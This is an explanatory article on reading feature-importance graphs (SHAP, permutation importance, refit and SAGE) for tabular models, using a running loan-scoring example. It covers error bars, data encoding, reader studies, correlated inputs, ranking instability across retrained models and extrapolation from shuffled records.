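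*InstaSHAP* (2025) argues that colour is a poor way to show a feature's values, and that a separate graph for each input, with the input's value on the horizontal axis and its effect on the vertical axis, is clearer. For readers unwilling to go through all of those graphs, it suggests removing the colour altogether. That would be a mistake for a column such as sex, where two colours are enough to identify the groups, but it makes more sense for income or age.

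The paper also describes it as surprising that beeswarm plots use the same red and blue as SHAP's other graphs. Red marks a contribution that raised the prediction in a graph of a single prediction, but it marks a high input value in a beeswarm plot. A red dot to the left of zero in a beeswarm plot therefore represents someone whose high value lowered the prediction.

### Separate bars for each group

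SHAP can also draw two bars for each input, one for men and one for women, each showing the mean absolute SHAP value within the group. If the analyst has not chosen groups, the software can form them with a decision tree that separates people whose SHAP values differ most. On the income data, that tree separated people with high capital gains from those with low ones. The automatic split may reveal a group that nobody thought to check, but it might not correspond to any protected attribute.

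These charts are easy to misread. Suppose two thirds of applicants are men and the model takes 0.3 off every woman's score. This lowers the average score by 0.1, so each woman's SHAP value for sex is −0.2 and each man's is +0.1. The chart shows a bar of 0.2 for women and a bar of 0.1 for men. The women's bar is longer only because there are fewer women, not because sex matters twice as much for them. If half of the applicants were women, both bars would be 0.15 long and the chart would look like equal treatment, although the penalty would still be 0.3. Averages that keep the sign, −0.15 for women and +0.15 for men, would reveal the penalty.

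Another option in SHAP brackets together the bars of inputs that carry much the same information.

### Box plots and error bars

Permutation importance shuffles each column several times, and a box plot shows how much the results vary. scikit-learn's *Permutation Importance vs Random Forest Feature Importance (MDI)* draws one for a model that predicts who survived the Titanic. It shuffles each column ten times and draws one box per column, with the drop in accuracy on the horizontal axis and a dashed line at zero. The box covers the middle half of the ten results, the line inside it is the median, and the whiskers extend to the more extreme results. Sex and ticket class have the largest drops, and the two columns of random values lie close to the dashed line. A useless column can fall slightly below zero, because a shuffle sometimes improves the predictions by luck.

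scikit-learn shuffles each column only five times by default, according to Debian's *_permutation_importance.py*, a copy of the library's source code. Five results are too few for a useful box.

A narrow box can also be misleading. In an example on the manual page *sklearn.inspection.permutation importance*, the first of three columns matches the outcome perfectly and the other two contain the number 9 in all six rows. Over ten shuffles, the first column has an average importance of 0.47 with a standard deviation of 0.22. The other two get exactly 0 in every shuffle, because shuffling identical values changes nothing. If a lender's test data contained only men, sex would get a bar of zero and the narrowest possible box, however heavily the model relied on it.

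Error bars, the thin lines that mark uncertainty at the end of a bar, can show variation from the shuffling, from the sample of people or from retraining. Suppose the lender tests Version A on 50 applicants and the noise has variance 0.25. The standard deviation of R's importance from one shuffle to the next is about 0.32, and averaging 30 shuffles reduces it to 0.06. But the standard deviation from one sample of 50 applicants to another would be about 0.42, even if the lender averaged over every possible shuffle. An error bar based on the shuffles alone would therefore make R's importance of 2.0 look about seven times more precise than it is. With 5,000 applicants, the standard deviation between samples falls to about 0.04.

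*Randomized Ablation Feature Importance* (2019) sets out an interval for each case, one with the data held fixed and one for the wider population. Both have the form

importance ± 1.96 × standard deviation of the individual results / √(number of results)

and aim to contain the true value 95% of the time. The same formula works for mean absolute SHAP, where each person's absolute SHAP value is one result. With 50 applicants, the bar for R is 0.80 ± 0.17 and the bar for D is 0.32 ± 0.07, so the order of the two is fairly safe.

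Bars of similar length can swap places when the graph is drawn from a different sample of data. Neuhof and Benjamini (2023), in *Confident Feature Ranking*, trained one model on bicycle rental data and computed SHAP values for that same model on 1,000 samples of 50 observations each. The bars appeared in one order in 69.4% of the samples and in another, with the month and the working-day marker ranked differently, in 29.1%.

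Neuhof and Benjamini propose putting an interval around each feature's rank. The method compares every pair of features, using the differences between their importance values for the same people, and applies a stricter threshold for significance because there are so many pairs. With rank 1 at the top,

best possible rank = 1 + number of features that are significantly more important

worst possible rank = total number of features − number that are significantly less important

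If five of a lender's 20 columns are significantly more important than sex and six are significantly less important, sex ranks somewhere between 6th and 14th. A chart that put it 11th, just below the default limit of ten, would be poor evidence that sex is outside the top ten. These rank intervals can be wide because the method is designed so that all of them are correct at once with, say, 95% probability. They also don't account for variation from retraining the model.

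Cut-offs can also hide an input. An example in the scikit-learn manual predicts the progress of diabetes and lists only the features whose average importance over 30 shuffles is more than two standard deviations above zero. Sex is on the list when the score is R², with an importance of 0.056 and a standard deviation of 0.023, but not when the score is percentage error, even though the model and the patients are the same.

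The cut-off is stricter than it looks because it uses the standard deviation of single shuffles. The average of 30 shuffles varies much less, with a standard error of about 0.004, so chance variation in the shuffling clearly doesn't explain the drop in R² on these patients. The cut-off doesn't show whether the drop would hold for other patients.

Variation from retraining matters when the graph describes the training algorithm, so that each bar is an average over k retrained models. (Correlated inputs make the bars especially likely to change.) As Ewald and colleagues explain, the usual formula for the uncertainty of an average gives too small a result here, because the models share some of their training data. Golchian and Wright (2025), in *Imputation Uncertainty in Interpretable Machine Learning Methods*, use a correction:

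variance of the average = (1/k + n_test / n_train) × variance of the k results

Here n_test and n_train are the numbers of cases in the test and training sets. They use 15 retrained models.

Suppose sex has an average permutation importance of 0.02, with a standard deviation of 0.02, across 15 models that are each trained on 80% of the data and tested on the rest. Without the correction, the 95% interval runs from 0.009 to 0.031, which suggests that the algorithm tends to use sex. With the correction, the interval runs from −0.004 to 0.044 and includes zero. The correction relies on strong assumptions that often fail in practice, according to Golchian and Wright, but it improves the estimate.

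A complaint about last year's decisions concerns a single model, so the lender should leave this retraining variation out of the error bar.

### How the data are encoded

A graph has one bar per column, so its bars depend on how the dataset divides facts about people into columns. Race, for instance, often becomes several yes-or-no columns, one per category (one-hot encoding). The graph then has separate bars for "race = White", "race = Black" and so on, but none for race as a whole.

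In *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation*, Hwang, Bell and colleagues (2025) note that such explanations can be redundant or odd. An explanation of a medical model's output might credit a person for "smoker = no" being true and again for "smoker = yes" being false. To get the total effect of race, the researchers add up the SHAP values of all the race columns.

To combine the race columns into one bar, the analyst should first add each person's signed SHAP values, then take the absolute value of each total and average over people. If an applicant's SHAP values are +0.3 for one race column and −0.1 for another, her total is 0.2. Adding up the finished bars would count her as 0.4, because each bar is an average of absolute values. For permutation importance, the equivalent is to shuffle the race columns together, so that each applicant receives all of another person's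 race values.

Age raises a different problem, because a lender can record it exactly or in bands. Hwang and colleagues tested this on census data for 46,144 people in Virginia, training a separate model for each version of the age column to predict who earned over $50,000. With more bands, age had larger SHAP values on average and ranked closer to the top. For some individuals, its rank changed by as much as 20 places compared with exact age. When exact age had been a person's most important feature, banding often lowered its rank by three to five places. The effect was larger for some age groups than for others.

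The effects were similar for race. Race originally had four categories (White, Black, Asian and other), and each alternative kept one and merged the rest. The average SHAP value of race fell in every case. With "White" and "everyone else", the average fell only slightly, but race was the most important feature for far fewer people. With "Asian" and "everyone else", race was also the most important feature for fewer people, but its average SHAP value among those few was higher than before.

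Hwang and colleagues retrained the model each time, so a shorter bar isn't necessarily an error. A model given only broad age bands can't distinguish a 31-year-old from a 39-year-old in the same band, so it may really rely on age less. But if two lenders' models encode age differently, comparing their bars doesn't show which lender treats age more fairly.

Missing values have a similar effect. Golchian and Wright randomly deleted 40% of the values in data on 1,599 red wines and filled each gap with the average of its column. Training on the filled-in data raised the model's average squared error in predicting wine quality from 0.41 to 0.48 and made the importance of alcohol, the top feature, far too low. Multiple imputation, which fills each gap several times with different plausible values and combines the results, kept the error at 0.42.

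The lending example shows how much the measure matters. The table gives the importance of R after the lender changes how it records the index and retrains the model.

| How the lender records R | Permutation importance | Mean absolute SHAP |
|---|---|---|
| Exact value | 2.00 | 0.80 |
| Two bands, above and below average | 1.27 | 0.80 |
| Exact value, with 40% missing at random and replaced by the average | 1.20 | 0.48 |

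With two bands, the best model adds 0.80 for everyone above the average and subtracts 0.80 for everyone below it. The average size of R's effect doesn't change, so the SHAP bar stays the same length. But an applicant with an index of 1.2 now gets 0.80 instead of 1.2, and one with an index of 0.1 gets 0.80 instead of 0.1. Permutation importance does fall, because the bands lose some of the information that made the predictions accurate.

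A model's owner can also deliberately make a graph understate the importance of a sensitive input. Hwang and colleagues recommend that audits cover data preparation as well as the model.

### What readers make of the graphs

*Interpreting Interpretability* (Kaur, Nori and colleagues, 2020) was an early test of whether data scientists understand these graphs, and the results were discouraging. The study used census data on income and two tools, SHAP and one that draws graphs of a generalised additive model, which adds up a separate curve for each input.

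The researchers first watched 11 data scientists at a large technology company work with data that contained deliberate faults. For example, they had replaced the ages of 10% of the high earners with 38, the average, which made the predicted income jump at that age. Four of the 11 noticed a problem, but one participant said of the jump, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense." Three noticed a problem with two education columns that held the same information. On average, participants found 2.5 of the six issues, yet they rated their understanding of the graphs at 5.6 out of 7.

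The researchers then surveyed 197 people with experience of machine learning. Participants had a tutorial on their tool, but only 1.9% could accurately describe what the score axis of the global graph represented. Another 1.9% were partly right, 48.2% did little more than repeat the axis title, and 48% didn't understand the axis. Many in this group thought the scores were the model's predictions or the true outcomes.

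About half of the participants saw graphs with the feature names rearranged, so that the least important inputs appeared to be the most important. These participants had less confidence that the model was reasonable. But few people in either group voiced suspicion about the data, the model or the tool, and about two thirds of all participants rated the model as fairly ready for use. People with more machine learning experience were more cautious.

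Some participants treated the graphs as a test for bias. One looked at the top features and concluded that ethnicity and gender had little influence on the model. Others expected the tools to check automatically for unfair outcomes, but neither could. The study is six years old and the survey used still images, so the exact percentages may not apply to today's users. Still, a fuller tutorial alone is unlikely to solve the problem, since these participants already had one.

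More recent evidence on global graphs is thin. In *The explanation dialogues* (2025), a study of explanations under the EU's data protection law, experts looked at a global SHAP plot for a credit model. They judged it hard for an average consumer to understand and of little use for exercising individual rights. One said it didn't help make the case that a person was creditworthy. That is a fair complaint, but a local explanation is the right tool for that purpose.

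*Your Model Is Unfair, Are You Even Aware?* (Kaufman, Endres and colleagues, 2025) reports a much larger study, with 818 participants who were mostly not experts. The study tested only explanations of single predictions, so it isn't direct evidence of how people read global graphs. Each participant saw seven loan applications, each with the model's decision and a graph explaining it. The main model was clearly biased, giving loans to 24% of men and 1.4% of women in the test data.

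Across six existing types of graph, people who understood the model better trusted it slightly less (a correlation of −0.28), apparently because they were more likely to see the bias. When the researchers controlled for perceived bias, understanding had no significant effect on trust.

Three experiments then changed one thing at a time. The effects below are in standard deviations, so 0.2 is small and 0.8 is large.

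| Change | Understanding | Perceived bias | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Show the size and direction of each effect explicitly | +0.68 | +0.22 | −0.26 |
| Replace the biased model with a fairer one | −0.16 | −0.33 | +0.44 |
| Use a design meant to make bias less noticeable | −0.07 | −0.27 | +0.20 |

The last row is worrying for anyone who relies on a lender's own graphs. The design alone made people trust the model a little more, even though the model was just as biased and they understood it almost equally well. Self-interest had a much bigger effect, as participants trusted the model far more when they expected it to give them a loan or agreed that it should refuse them one.

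The model had only five inputs, including sex, and Kaufman and colleagues acknowledge that seeing sex listed may have primed people to suspect bias. Some participants judged even the fairer model discriminatory because sex and age were among its inputs. Readers of a global graph might react the same way to a near-zero bar for sex, but the study didn't test that.

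## Correlated inputs that share, hide or swap importance

Versions A and B of the lending model give every applicant the same score, but the four identical residence columns in Version B make its importance graph look quite different.

If an analyst shuffles only R1 in Version B, the other three columns still hold the applicant's true index and supply three quarters of its weight. The prediction misses by

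0.25(R − R1′) + noise

where R1′ is the shuffled-in value. The permutation importance of R1 is therefore 0.25² × 2 = 0.125, compared with 2.0 for the single column in Version A. Its mean absolute SHAP is 0.25 × 0.80 = 0.20, compared with 0.80. The debt ratio stays at 0.32 on both measures, so it moves from the bottom of each graph to the top. Someone checking whether the lender scores people by neighbourhood would see one long bar for debt and four short ones below it, although the neighbourhood affects every score as much as before.

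The same arithmetic works for any number of copies. If k identical columns share the weight equally, each has a weight of 1/k, and

permutation importance of each copy = 2.0 / k²

mean absolute SHAP of each copy = 0.80 / k

With two copies, each would still rank above debt, at 0.50 by permutation and 0.40 by SHAP. A third copy puts debt first on both measures. The permutation bars shrink faster because they depend on the square of the weight. For the same reason, the four bars of 0.125 add up to only 0.5, not the original 2.0. As with the columns for race, shuffling the four columns together restores the 2.0, and adding up their SHAP values for each applicant before averaging restores the 0.80.

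| Measure | Each residence column in Version B | All four together | Debt ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permutation importance | 0.125 | 2.00 | 0.32 |
| Mean absolute SHAP | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.32 |
| Refit importance | 0 | 1.00 | 0.16 |
| SAGE | 0.25 | 1.00 | 0.16 |

Refit importance hides the index completely because any three of its columns can replace the fourth, so only debt has a visible bar. SAGE divides a fixed total among the columns, and each copy's share stays larger than debt's until there are seven copies.

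The four columns need not have equal weights. A model with weights of 1, 0, 0 and 0 makes the same predictions, but its graph has one bar of 2.0 and three of zero. Weights of 3, −2, 0 and 0 also give the same predictions, but the permutation importance is 18 for R1 and 8 for R2. Bars for correlated inputs can therefore be far too long or far too short, partly because shuffling one copy creates applicants whose copies disagree, which never happens in the real data.

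### An accurate model with no important inputs

Near-copies of a column can have much the same effect as exact copies, which are rare in real data. scikit-learn's *Permutation Importance with Multicollinear or Correlated Features* trains a random forest of 100 trees to classify breast tumours as malignant or benign from 30 measurements. Several of these, such as radius, perimeter and area, describe nearly the same thing. The forest classifies about 97% of new cases correctly, yet shuffling any one column of the training data lowers the accuracy by at most 1.2 percentage points. On the test data, the changes look like chance.

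The forest must still depend on some of its inputs. At each split, a tree can use only a random selection of columns, so some trees rely on the perimeter and others on the radius or the area. If the analyst shuffles the perimeter, the trees that rely on other columns still have good information and usually outweigh the rest. Shuffling can also weaken the forest's predictions without changing its accuracy, which changes only when the predicted class of a tumour does.

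According to the manual, other kinds of model may not behave this way. A single tree that splits only on the perimeter would lose most of its accuracy if the analyst shuffled that column. The radius column contains duplicate information, but it can limit the loss only if the model uses it.

### Useless inputs at the top of the graph

Correlation can also lengthen the bars of inputs that have no effect on the outcome. In *Decorrelated feature importance from local sample weighting*, Fröhlich, Durst and Behr (2025) simulated 1,000 cases with five columns. The outcome was x1 + x2 plus noise. The other three columns had no effect, but each correlated at 0.8 with every other column. When x1 and x2 also correlated at 0.8 with each other, they had the longest bars in a graph of a random forest's impurity importance. When x1 and x2 correlated at only 0.5, the three useless columns ranked above both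 of them, on average over 1,000 runs.

The reason is easiest to see at the first split of a tree, which tends to use the column that best tracks the outcome. With a correlation of 0.5, the sum x1 + x2 has a variance of 1 + 1 + 2 × 0.5 = 3. The correlations of x1 and x3 with this sum are:

x1: (1 + 0.5) / √3 = 0.87

x3: (0.8 + 0.8) / √3 = 0.92

The useless column, x3, ranks above the true causes because it is a good proxy for both of them, whereas x1 matches itself perfectly but is a poor proxy for x2. If x1 and x2 correlate at 0.8, the figures are 0.95 for x1 and 0.84 for x3, so the true causes rank higher.

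A proxy can reach the top of a graph in the same way. Suppose arrears depend on job security and savings, which are moderately correlated with each other, and a neighbourhood index is strongly correlated with both. A forest may then split on the index more than on either cause, although the index has no effect of its own.

Another example from the same researchers shows correlation hiding a real effect. Two yes-or-no columns, x1 and x2, agree for 80% of people, and half of the people have a "yes" in each column. The expected outcome is:

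| | x2 = no | x2 = yes |
|---|---|---|
| x1 = no | 0 | −3 |
| x1 = yes | 5 | 2 |

Changing x2 from "no" to "yes" always lowers the outcome by 3. But most people with a "yes" for x2 also have a "yes" for x1, and a "yes" for x1 raises the outcome by 5. The average outcome is therefore exactly 1 whether x2 is "yes" or "no", so a model trained on x2 alone would show no effect.

Fröhlich and colleagues propose removing the correlation during training. Before each split, their algorithm gives every training case a weight, so that the column under consideration is unrelated to the others in the weighted data:

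weight = (share of all people with this value) / (share with this value among people who match on the other columns)

For x2 above, someone whose two answers agree gets a weight of 0.5 / 0.8 = 0.625, and someone whose answers differ gets 0.5 / 0.2 = 2.5. All four combinations then count equally. The average outcome is now 2.5 for people who answered "no" to x2 and −0.5 for people who answered "yes", which shows the effect of −3.

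The price is a smaller effective sample, because the unusual people count for so much. The usual formula is

effective sample size = (sum of the weights)² / (sum of the squared weights)

which reduces 1,000 cases to 640 here. Stronger correlation would reduce them much further, so the algorithm sets a minimum and tolerates some remaining correlation.

In one simulation with 100 columns and 5,000 cases, Fröhlich and colleagues measured how well the graph separated the true causes from the useless columns, with 1 as a perfect score. An ordinary forest scored 0.417 and the weighted one 0.999, though the two were almost equally accurate on new data. With only 500 cases, both scored 0.417. The method can't correct the graph of a model already in use, because it trains a different forest.

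### Shared information and who gets the credit

The refit importance of an input falls gradually as other columns come to carry the same information. Du, Roeder and Wasserman (2026), in *Disentangled Feature Importance*, simulated an outcome of 5x1 plus noise, with a second column, x2, that was correlated with x1 but had no effect of its own. For normally distributed inputs with variance 1, the refit importance of x1 in such a model is

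weight² × (1 − correlation²)

This gives 24 when the correlation is 0.2 and 9 when it is 0.8. The refit bars in the simulation shrank in the same way, while a Shapley measure of accuracy, like SAGE, gave x1 at least 16 and assigned some importance to x2. In the lending example, adding a second column that correlated at 0.95 with R but held no extra predictive information would reduce R's refit importance from 1.0 to about 0.10, so Debt would rank first at 0.16.

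In a second simulation, two correlated inputs had equal, curved effects on the outcome. Both the refit measures and the Shapley measure were well below what the researchers considered correct. The Shapley result is surprising, since the shares should add up to the whole improvement in accuracy. The shortfall may come from how the researchers estimated the shares, using a random forest and only 100 random samples, rather than from the Shapley formula.

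Their own measure, disentangled feature importance, has three steps:

1. Convert the correlated inputs into the same number of independent hidden factors.
2. Measure how much each factor contributes to the prediction.
3. Pass each factor's importance back to the original inputs, according to how strongly each input varies with that factor.

For the first simulation, with a correlation of 0.8, this gives 17 to x1 and 8 to x2. These add up to 25, the variance of 5x1. Whether 8 is a sensible score for a column with no effect depends on the purpose. Du and colleagues recommend refit importance for choosing which columns to keep, because shared information is redundant for that purpose. They intend their own measure to show which columns carry the information that predicts the outcome. For an auditor, the score of 8 is a useful hint that x2 could serve as a proxy, but it doesn't show that any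 model relies on it.

The scores also depend on how the analyst constructs the hidden factors. In one of the paper's examples, two identical columns each receive the full importance of the information they share. With the formula for normally distributed inputs, two near-identical columns would each receive about half. In Version B, each residence column would score 1.0 under the first approach and about 0.25 under the second. Du and colleagues accept that changing the construction changes what the score measures, and recommend reporting which construction was used.

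### Rankings that flip when the model is retrained

Many training algorithms make random choices, such as which rows to use for each tree. When inputs are correlated, changing the random seed (the number that sets these choices) can produce a model that predicts about as well but has a different ranking of input importance.

Boosted trees are especially prone to this, as Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, explain. Suppose two columns carry nearly the same information. Whichever one the first tree happens to split on accounts for most of what they share. Later trees work on the errors that remain, and the second column has less to offer them. For two columns with correlation ρ, the researchers derive

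splits on the first column / splits on the second = 1 / (1 − ρ²)

At a correlation of 0.9, the formula predicts a ratio of 5.3. In tests the ratio was only about 2, both for trees with a single split and for trees six splits deep, so the formula predicts the size of the effect poorly. A random forest has less of this problem because its trees don't build on one another, so the columns' shares even out as the number of trees grows.

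The researchers trained 50 boosted models on the same kind of breast cancer data as in the scikit-learn example and ranked the inputs by mean absolute SHAP. The largest perimeter and the largest area measured in each tumour correlate at 0.98, and their order flipped 48% of the time, close to the maximum of 50%. Highly correlated inputs can still keep a stable order when one is clearly more important than the other. The average area and a measure of how dented the tumour's outline is correlate at 0.82, but their order flipped only 2% of the time.

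How often two inputs flip order also depends on the importance measure. In a comparison on these data, 41% of all pairs flipped more than 10% of the time under SHAP, and 91% did under permutation importance.

Some of this variation came from the test patients, because the experiment used a different set for each seed. When the researchers used the same test patients every time, the share of unstable pairs fell from 37% to 23%. When they also turned off the random selection of rows and columns in training, all 50 models ranked the inputs identically. A lender that retrains every month would still have this problem, because new loans would change the model. In the experiment, training on different random selections of 80% of the patients was enough to make about 10% of the pairs unstable.

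### The Attribution Impossibility

Caraker and colleagues prove that no ranking can solve this problem completely. They set three requirements:

- **Faithful:** if one input is more important than another in a model, the ranking puts it higher.
- **Stable:** the ranking is the same for every model that the training could have produced.
- **Complete:** the ranking orders every pair of inputs, with no ties.

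By the theorem, no ranking can meet all three if, for some pair of inputs, training can produce one model in which the first is more important and another in which the second is. For example, one version of the lending model could have weights of 0.4, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.2 on the residence columns, and another could have 0.2, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.2. A complete ranking has to put either R1 or R2 higher. If it puts R1 higher, a stable ranking must do so for both models, but R2 is more important in the second, so the ranking isn't faithful. Putting R2 higher fails for the first model in the same way. The researchers also checked the proof with Lean, a program that verifies mathematical arguments.

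The proof is short because it assumes that two models have different orders of importance, and one list can't match both. The more interesting claim is that ordinary training produces such models. The argument is that if two inputs are interchangeable in the data, any model that relies more on one has an equally accurate mirror image that relies more on the other. An algorithm that treats all columns alike is equally likely to produce either model, so each order comes up half the time.

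Correlated inputs are not always interchangeable, so the paper's headline claim that ranking collinear pairs "reduces to a coin flip" is too broad. In its data on 32,581 loans from the company Lending Club, the borrower's age and the length of the credit history correlate at 0.86, but age is about three times as important. The order of importance was stable for this pair and for the other two correlated pairs.

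The researchers trained 20 boosted models on each of 77 public datasets to see how common instability is. In 52 of the datasets (68%), at least one pair of inputs with a correlation above 0.5 changed order in more than 10% of the models. Among datasets with 20 or more inputs, 93% had such a pair.

These percentages are less alarming than they seem. The survey counted a dataset as unstable if it had any unstable correlated pair, even two inputs with tiny bars near the bottom of the graph, although Caraker and colleagues introduce the result as a change in the "most important feature". A dataset with 100 inputs has 4,950 pairs, so it has many chances to count as unstable. The researchers call 68% conservative because testing only 20 models can miss an unstable pair, but it can also make a fairly stable pair look unstable. By their calculation, a pair that truly flips 5% of the time has a 7.5%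 chance of crossing the threshold. A dataset with 100 such pairs would almost certainly count as unstable if the pairs were independent.

### What the theorem means for a proxy audit

The result of an audit for proxies can therefore depend on the training seed. Suppose a postcode and an income band are strongly correlated and equally important on average, and an auditor objects to the model if the postcode ranks higher. If two auditors each train their own copy with a different seed, each has a 50% chance of objecting, and they reach opposite conclusions half the time.

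The corollary is a good reason to audit the original model rather than a copy. An outsider without access to a lender's model might try to reproduce it from the same data with the same algorithm, but the copy could rely on the postcode much more or much less than the original does. It is also a good reason not to base a verdict on rank. If the postcode has a bar of 0.31 in one model and 0.29 in another, while income stays at 0.30, the postcode ranks above income in the first model and below it in the second, although the two models rely on the postcode almost equally.

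The weights of the lender's actual model are fixed once training is over, so a graph of that model does not rank the inputs at random. If the model relies more on the postcode than on income, a graph that shows this is correct, even if another seed would have produced a different model. Caraker and colleagues concede in their discussion that a fixed model gives a reproducible ranking, but elsewhere they write that the audit conclusion depends on the seed and not on the model's actual reliance. It can depend on both, because the seed helps to determine what the model relies on.

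The same distinction applies to the reasons lenders give for refusing loans. In a simulation with 10,000 applications and five correlated kinds of income, such as salary and bonus, the researchers compared 25 retrained models. For 43% of the refused applicants, the main reason for the refusal depended on which model the lender used. The researchers suggest averaging the explanations over many models to get a stable reason. But if an applicant was refused because of how one model scored her bonus, an average over 24 models that were never used to score her may give a reason that had little to do with the decision. The instability is still worth disclosing, since an applicant who acts on the stated reason may find that next month's model gives more weight to different inputs.

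### Clustering and grouping the inputs

The easiest way to deal with correlated inputs is to find them before drawing the graph. scikit-learn does this for the breast cancer data with Spearman correlation, which compares the order of the values in two columns instead of the values themselves. It defines the distance between two columns as 1 − |correlation|, merges the closest columns into larger and larger clusters, and draws the merges as a tree. The analyst chooses by eye where to cut the tree, keeps one column from each cluster and trains a new forest. The new forest is again about 97% accurate. With the near-duplicates gone, permutation importance can give meaningful results for the remaining columns.

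This needs only a table of correlations and one more round of training. For Version B, it would keep one residence column and lead back to Version A. But the graph then describes the new model, so the method suits a lender still building a model rather than an auditor examining past decisions. Pairwise correlation also misses some redundant columns. If a table has ten independent columns of equal variance and an eleventh containing their total, the total correlates at only 0.32 with each of the ten, although together they determine it exactly.

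SHAP measures redundancy by how well columns predict the outcome. It trains a small boosted model for every pair of inputs, or 190 models for 20 columns, and uses the results to calculate a distance between the inputs in each pair. The distance ranges from 0, for inputs that can replace each other completely, to 1, for independent ones. The bar chart joins inputs whose distance is below 0.5, which in the income data are only marital status and relationship. A chart like this doesn't identify proxies for sex, because two columns can be interchangeable for predicting income but not for predicting sex, or the other way round.

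Columns can also be grouped without changing the model. Shuffling a group together or adding up its SHAP values person by person is quick, and the result describes the model actually in use. Adding up the finished SHAP bars gives the correct group total only if the columns push each person's score in the same direction. For the model with weights of 3 and −2 on two residence columns, the finished bars add up to 4.0, but the correct total is 0.80.

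The analyst has to choose the groups, and subject knowledge is often a better guide than a correlation threshold. Du and colleagues analysed 611 samples of HIV with 832 inputs, which previous researchers had sorted into 14 groups by biological function. The three highest-scoring groups all concerned how a particular antibody attaches to the virus, which would be hard to see in a graph with 832 separate bars. A lender could similarly group all the inputs that describe an applicant's address.

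A group's bar doesn't show which of its columns the model uses. If a group contains both income and postcode, a model that relies on income can look the same as one that relies on postcode. A graph for a bias check should therefore show each column's bar alongside the group total. Large groups also tend to have longer bars because they contain more columns.

### Averaging over models and reporting ranges

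For questions about the training algorithm, the analyst can average each input's bar over several retrained models. Caraker and colleagues recommend first checking whether the difference between two bars is larger than chance would explain:

Z = |average difference between the bars| / (standard deviation of the difference / √M)

where M is the number of models. They start with five models and treat the two inputs as tied if Z is below 1.96. For pairs that need a more precise comparison, the number of models required to keep the risk of the wrong order to 5% is about

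M = 2.71 × (standard deviation of the difference / true average difference)²

If two bars differ by 0.05 on average and the difference has a standard deviation of 0.15, the lender needs 25 models, which take 25 times as long to train as one. In a simulation with a correlation of 0.9, averaging over 25 models reduced flips from 19% to 4%.

Harder cases need many more models. In credit card data from Taiwan, bills from two consecutive months, correlated at about 0.95, still swapped places 16% of the time after averaging over 25 models. For the tumour measurements with a correlation of 0.98, the figure was 30% with 25 models and zero with 50. The zero is probably meaningless, because the researchers had only 50 models in total and so had no different set of 50 to compare. Their own formula gives about 120 as the number needed.

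*First-Mover Bias in Gradient Boosting Explanations* (2026) compares several approaches and finds that training a single very large boosted model worsens the instability caused by correlated inputs. This makes sense if each new tree builds on the first tree's choice.

An average also hides how much the models differ. Fisher and colleagues proposed reporting a range instead, which they call model class reliance. The analyst chooses a class of models, such as all linear ones, and how much more error than the best model's to allow. The range runs from the lowest to the highest reliance on an input among the models in the class within that limit.

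Suppose the lender with four residence columns accepts any linear model without negative weights whose squared error is within 0.01 of the minimum. The combined weight of the residence columns can then be anything from 0.9 to 1.1, and the weight of debt anything from 0.3 to 0.5. The ranges of permutation importance are:

| Input | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| R1 alone | 0 | 2.2 |
| All four residence columns | 1.8 | 2.2 |
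| Debt ratio | 0.24 | 0.40 |

The lender does not need R1, but no model in this class can predict this well without residence information. A graph of a single model could not have shown either fact. Both hold only for the chosen class and margin, and a wider margin would widen every range.

The range is difficult to find for more complicated models. *VAR* (2025), which presents a tool for exploring equally good models, notes that researchers can now list all the near-optimal decision trees and generalised additive models for a dataset. For neural networks, they can only collect a sample, which may miss the extremes.

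A modest number of models may be enough to rank inputs by importance. *SORTeD Rashomon Sets of Sparse Decision Trees* (2025) compares rankings based on at least 10,000 near-optimal trees with rankings based on fewer, using a score of 1 for the same order, 0 for no relation and −1 for the reverse. On the "bank" dataset, the single best tree scored −0.22 and the best 100 trees scored 0.64. On a diabetes dataset, the scores were 0.71 and 0.89. But these trees are small. A lender whose model combines hundreds of boosted trees could only examine a sample of models, which might not include the one that relies least on the postcode.

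## Shuffled records that could not exist

Shuffling R1 in Version B creates applicants whose copies of the same index disagree. Shuffling any column correlated with another causes a milder form of the problem. In the table below, four borrowers keep their ages while their years of employment are shuffled.

| Age | Years employed | Years employed after shuffling |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1 | 30 |
| 30 | 12 | 1 |
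| 40 | 21 | 12 |
| 60 | 30 | 21 |

After shuffling, the first borrower is a 20-year-old with 30 years of employment. *Variable importance without impossible data* (Mase, Owen and Seiler, 2022) gives stranger examples, such as a person who graduated from high school before being born, or a resident of Idaho who also lives in Los Angeles County. Hooker and Mentch point out that if a model has columns for sex and pregnancy, the shuffled data lists men as pregnant as often as women.

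When the correlation is strong, a large share of the shuffled records are unlike real ones. If two normally distributed columns have variance 1 and a correlation of 0.9, their values differ by less than 1.15 in 99% of real records. After a shuffle, the difference exceeds 1.15 in 42% of records. With a correlation of 0.5, only 7% of shuffled records exceed the corresponding 99% limit.

The model still returns a prediction for each of these records, even though their combinations of inputs are unlike any in the training data. This is called extrapolation. Training included no similar records to correct these predictions, so they depend on how the algorithm generalizes.

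### How extrapolation lengthens the bars

Suppose arrears depend only on age, and are 2.0 for borrowers under 35 and 0 for everyone else. In the training data, everyone under 35 has worked for less than 15 years and everyone older has worked for longer. A tree that splits on age and a tree that splits on years of employment therefore sort these borrowers identically. A random forest may well contain both kinds of tree, and we will assume it has half of each.

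For the shuffled 20-year-old, the age trees predict 2.0 and the employment trees predict 0, so the forest predicts 1.0. Her recorded arrears are still 2.0, which gives a squared error of 1.0. The prediction for the 40-year-old with 12 years of employment is off by the same amount in the other direction, and the predictions for the other two borrowers stay correct. The average squared error rises from 0 to 0.5, so years of employment gets a bar in the graph although it has no effect on arrears.

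The bar has some basis, because the forest does use the column. But the two kinds of tree make the same predictions for every borrower in the training data, so those data can't show which kind is right about a 20-year-old with 30 years of employment.

Hooker and Mentch identified this mechanism in 2019. They trained random forests on 200 cases in which the outcome was x1 plus noise, while x2 had no effect but correlated with x1 at 0.9. Near the training cases, the forests' predictions depended almost entirely on x1. Many of the shuffled records fell in the empty regions where one column was high and the other low, and there the predictions depended on both columns. A hundred small neural networks trained on such data disagreed with one another much more in the empty regions than near the data.

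Hooker and Mentch's main experiment used the ten inputs of known weight described earlier, five of which had a weight of 1. When the first two of those five had a correlation of 0.9, forests and neural networks ranked them above the other three, and often above an input with a weight of 1.2. They then lowered the pair's weights to 0.8 and varied the number of cases from 100 to 5,000. More data helped, but when the correlation was strong, the pair never ranked lower than fifth from the bottom on average, although they should have ranked fourth from the bottom based on their weights.

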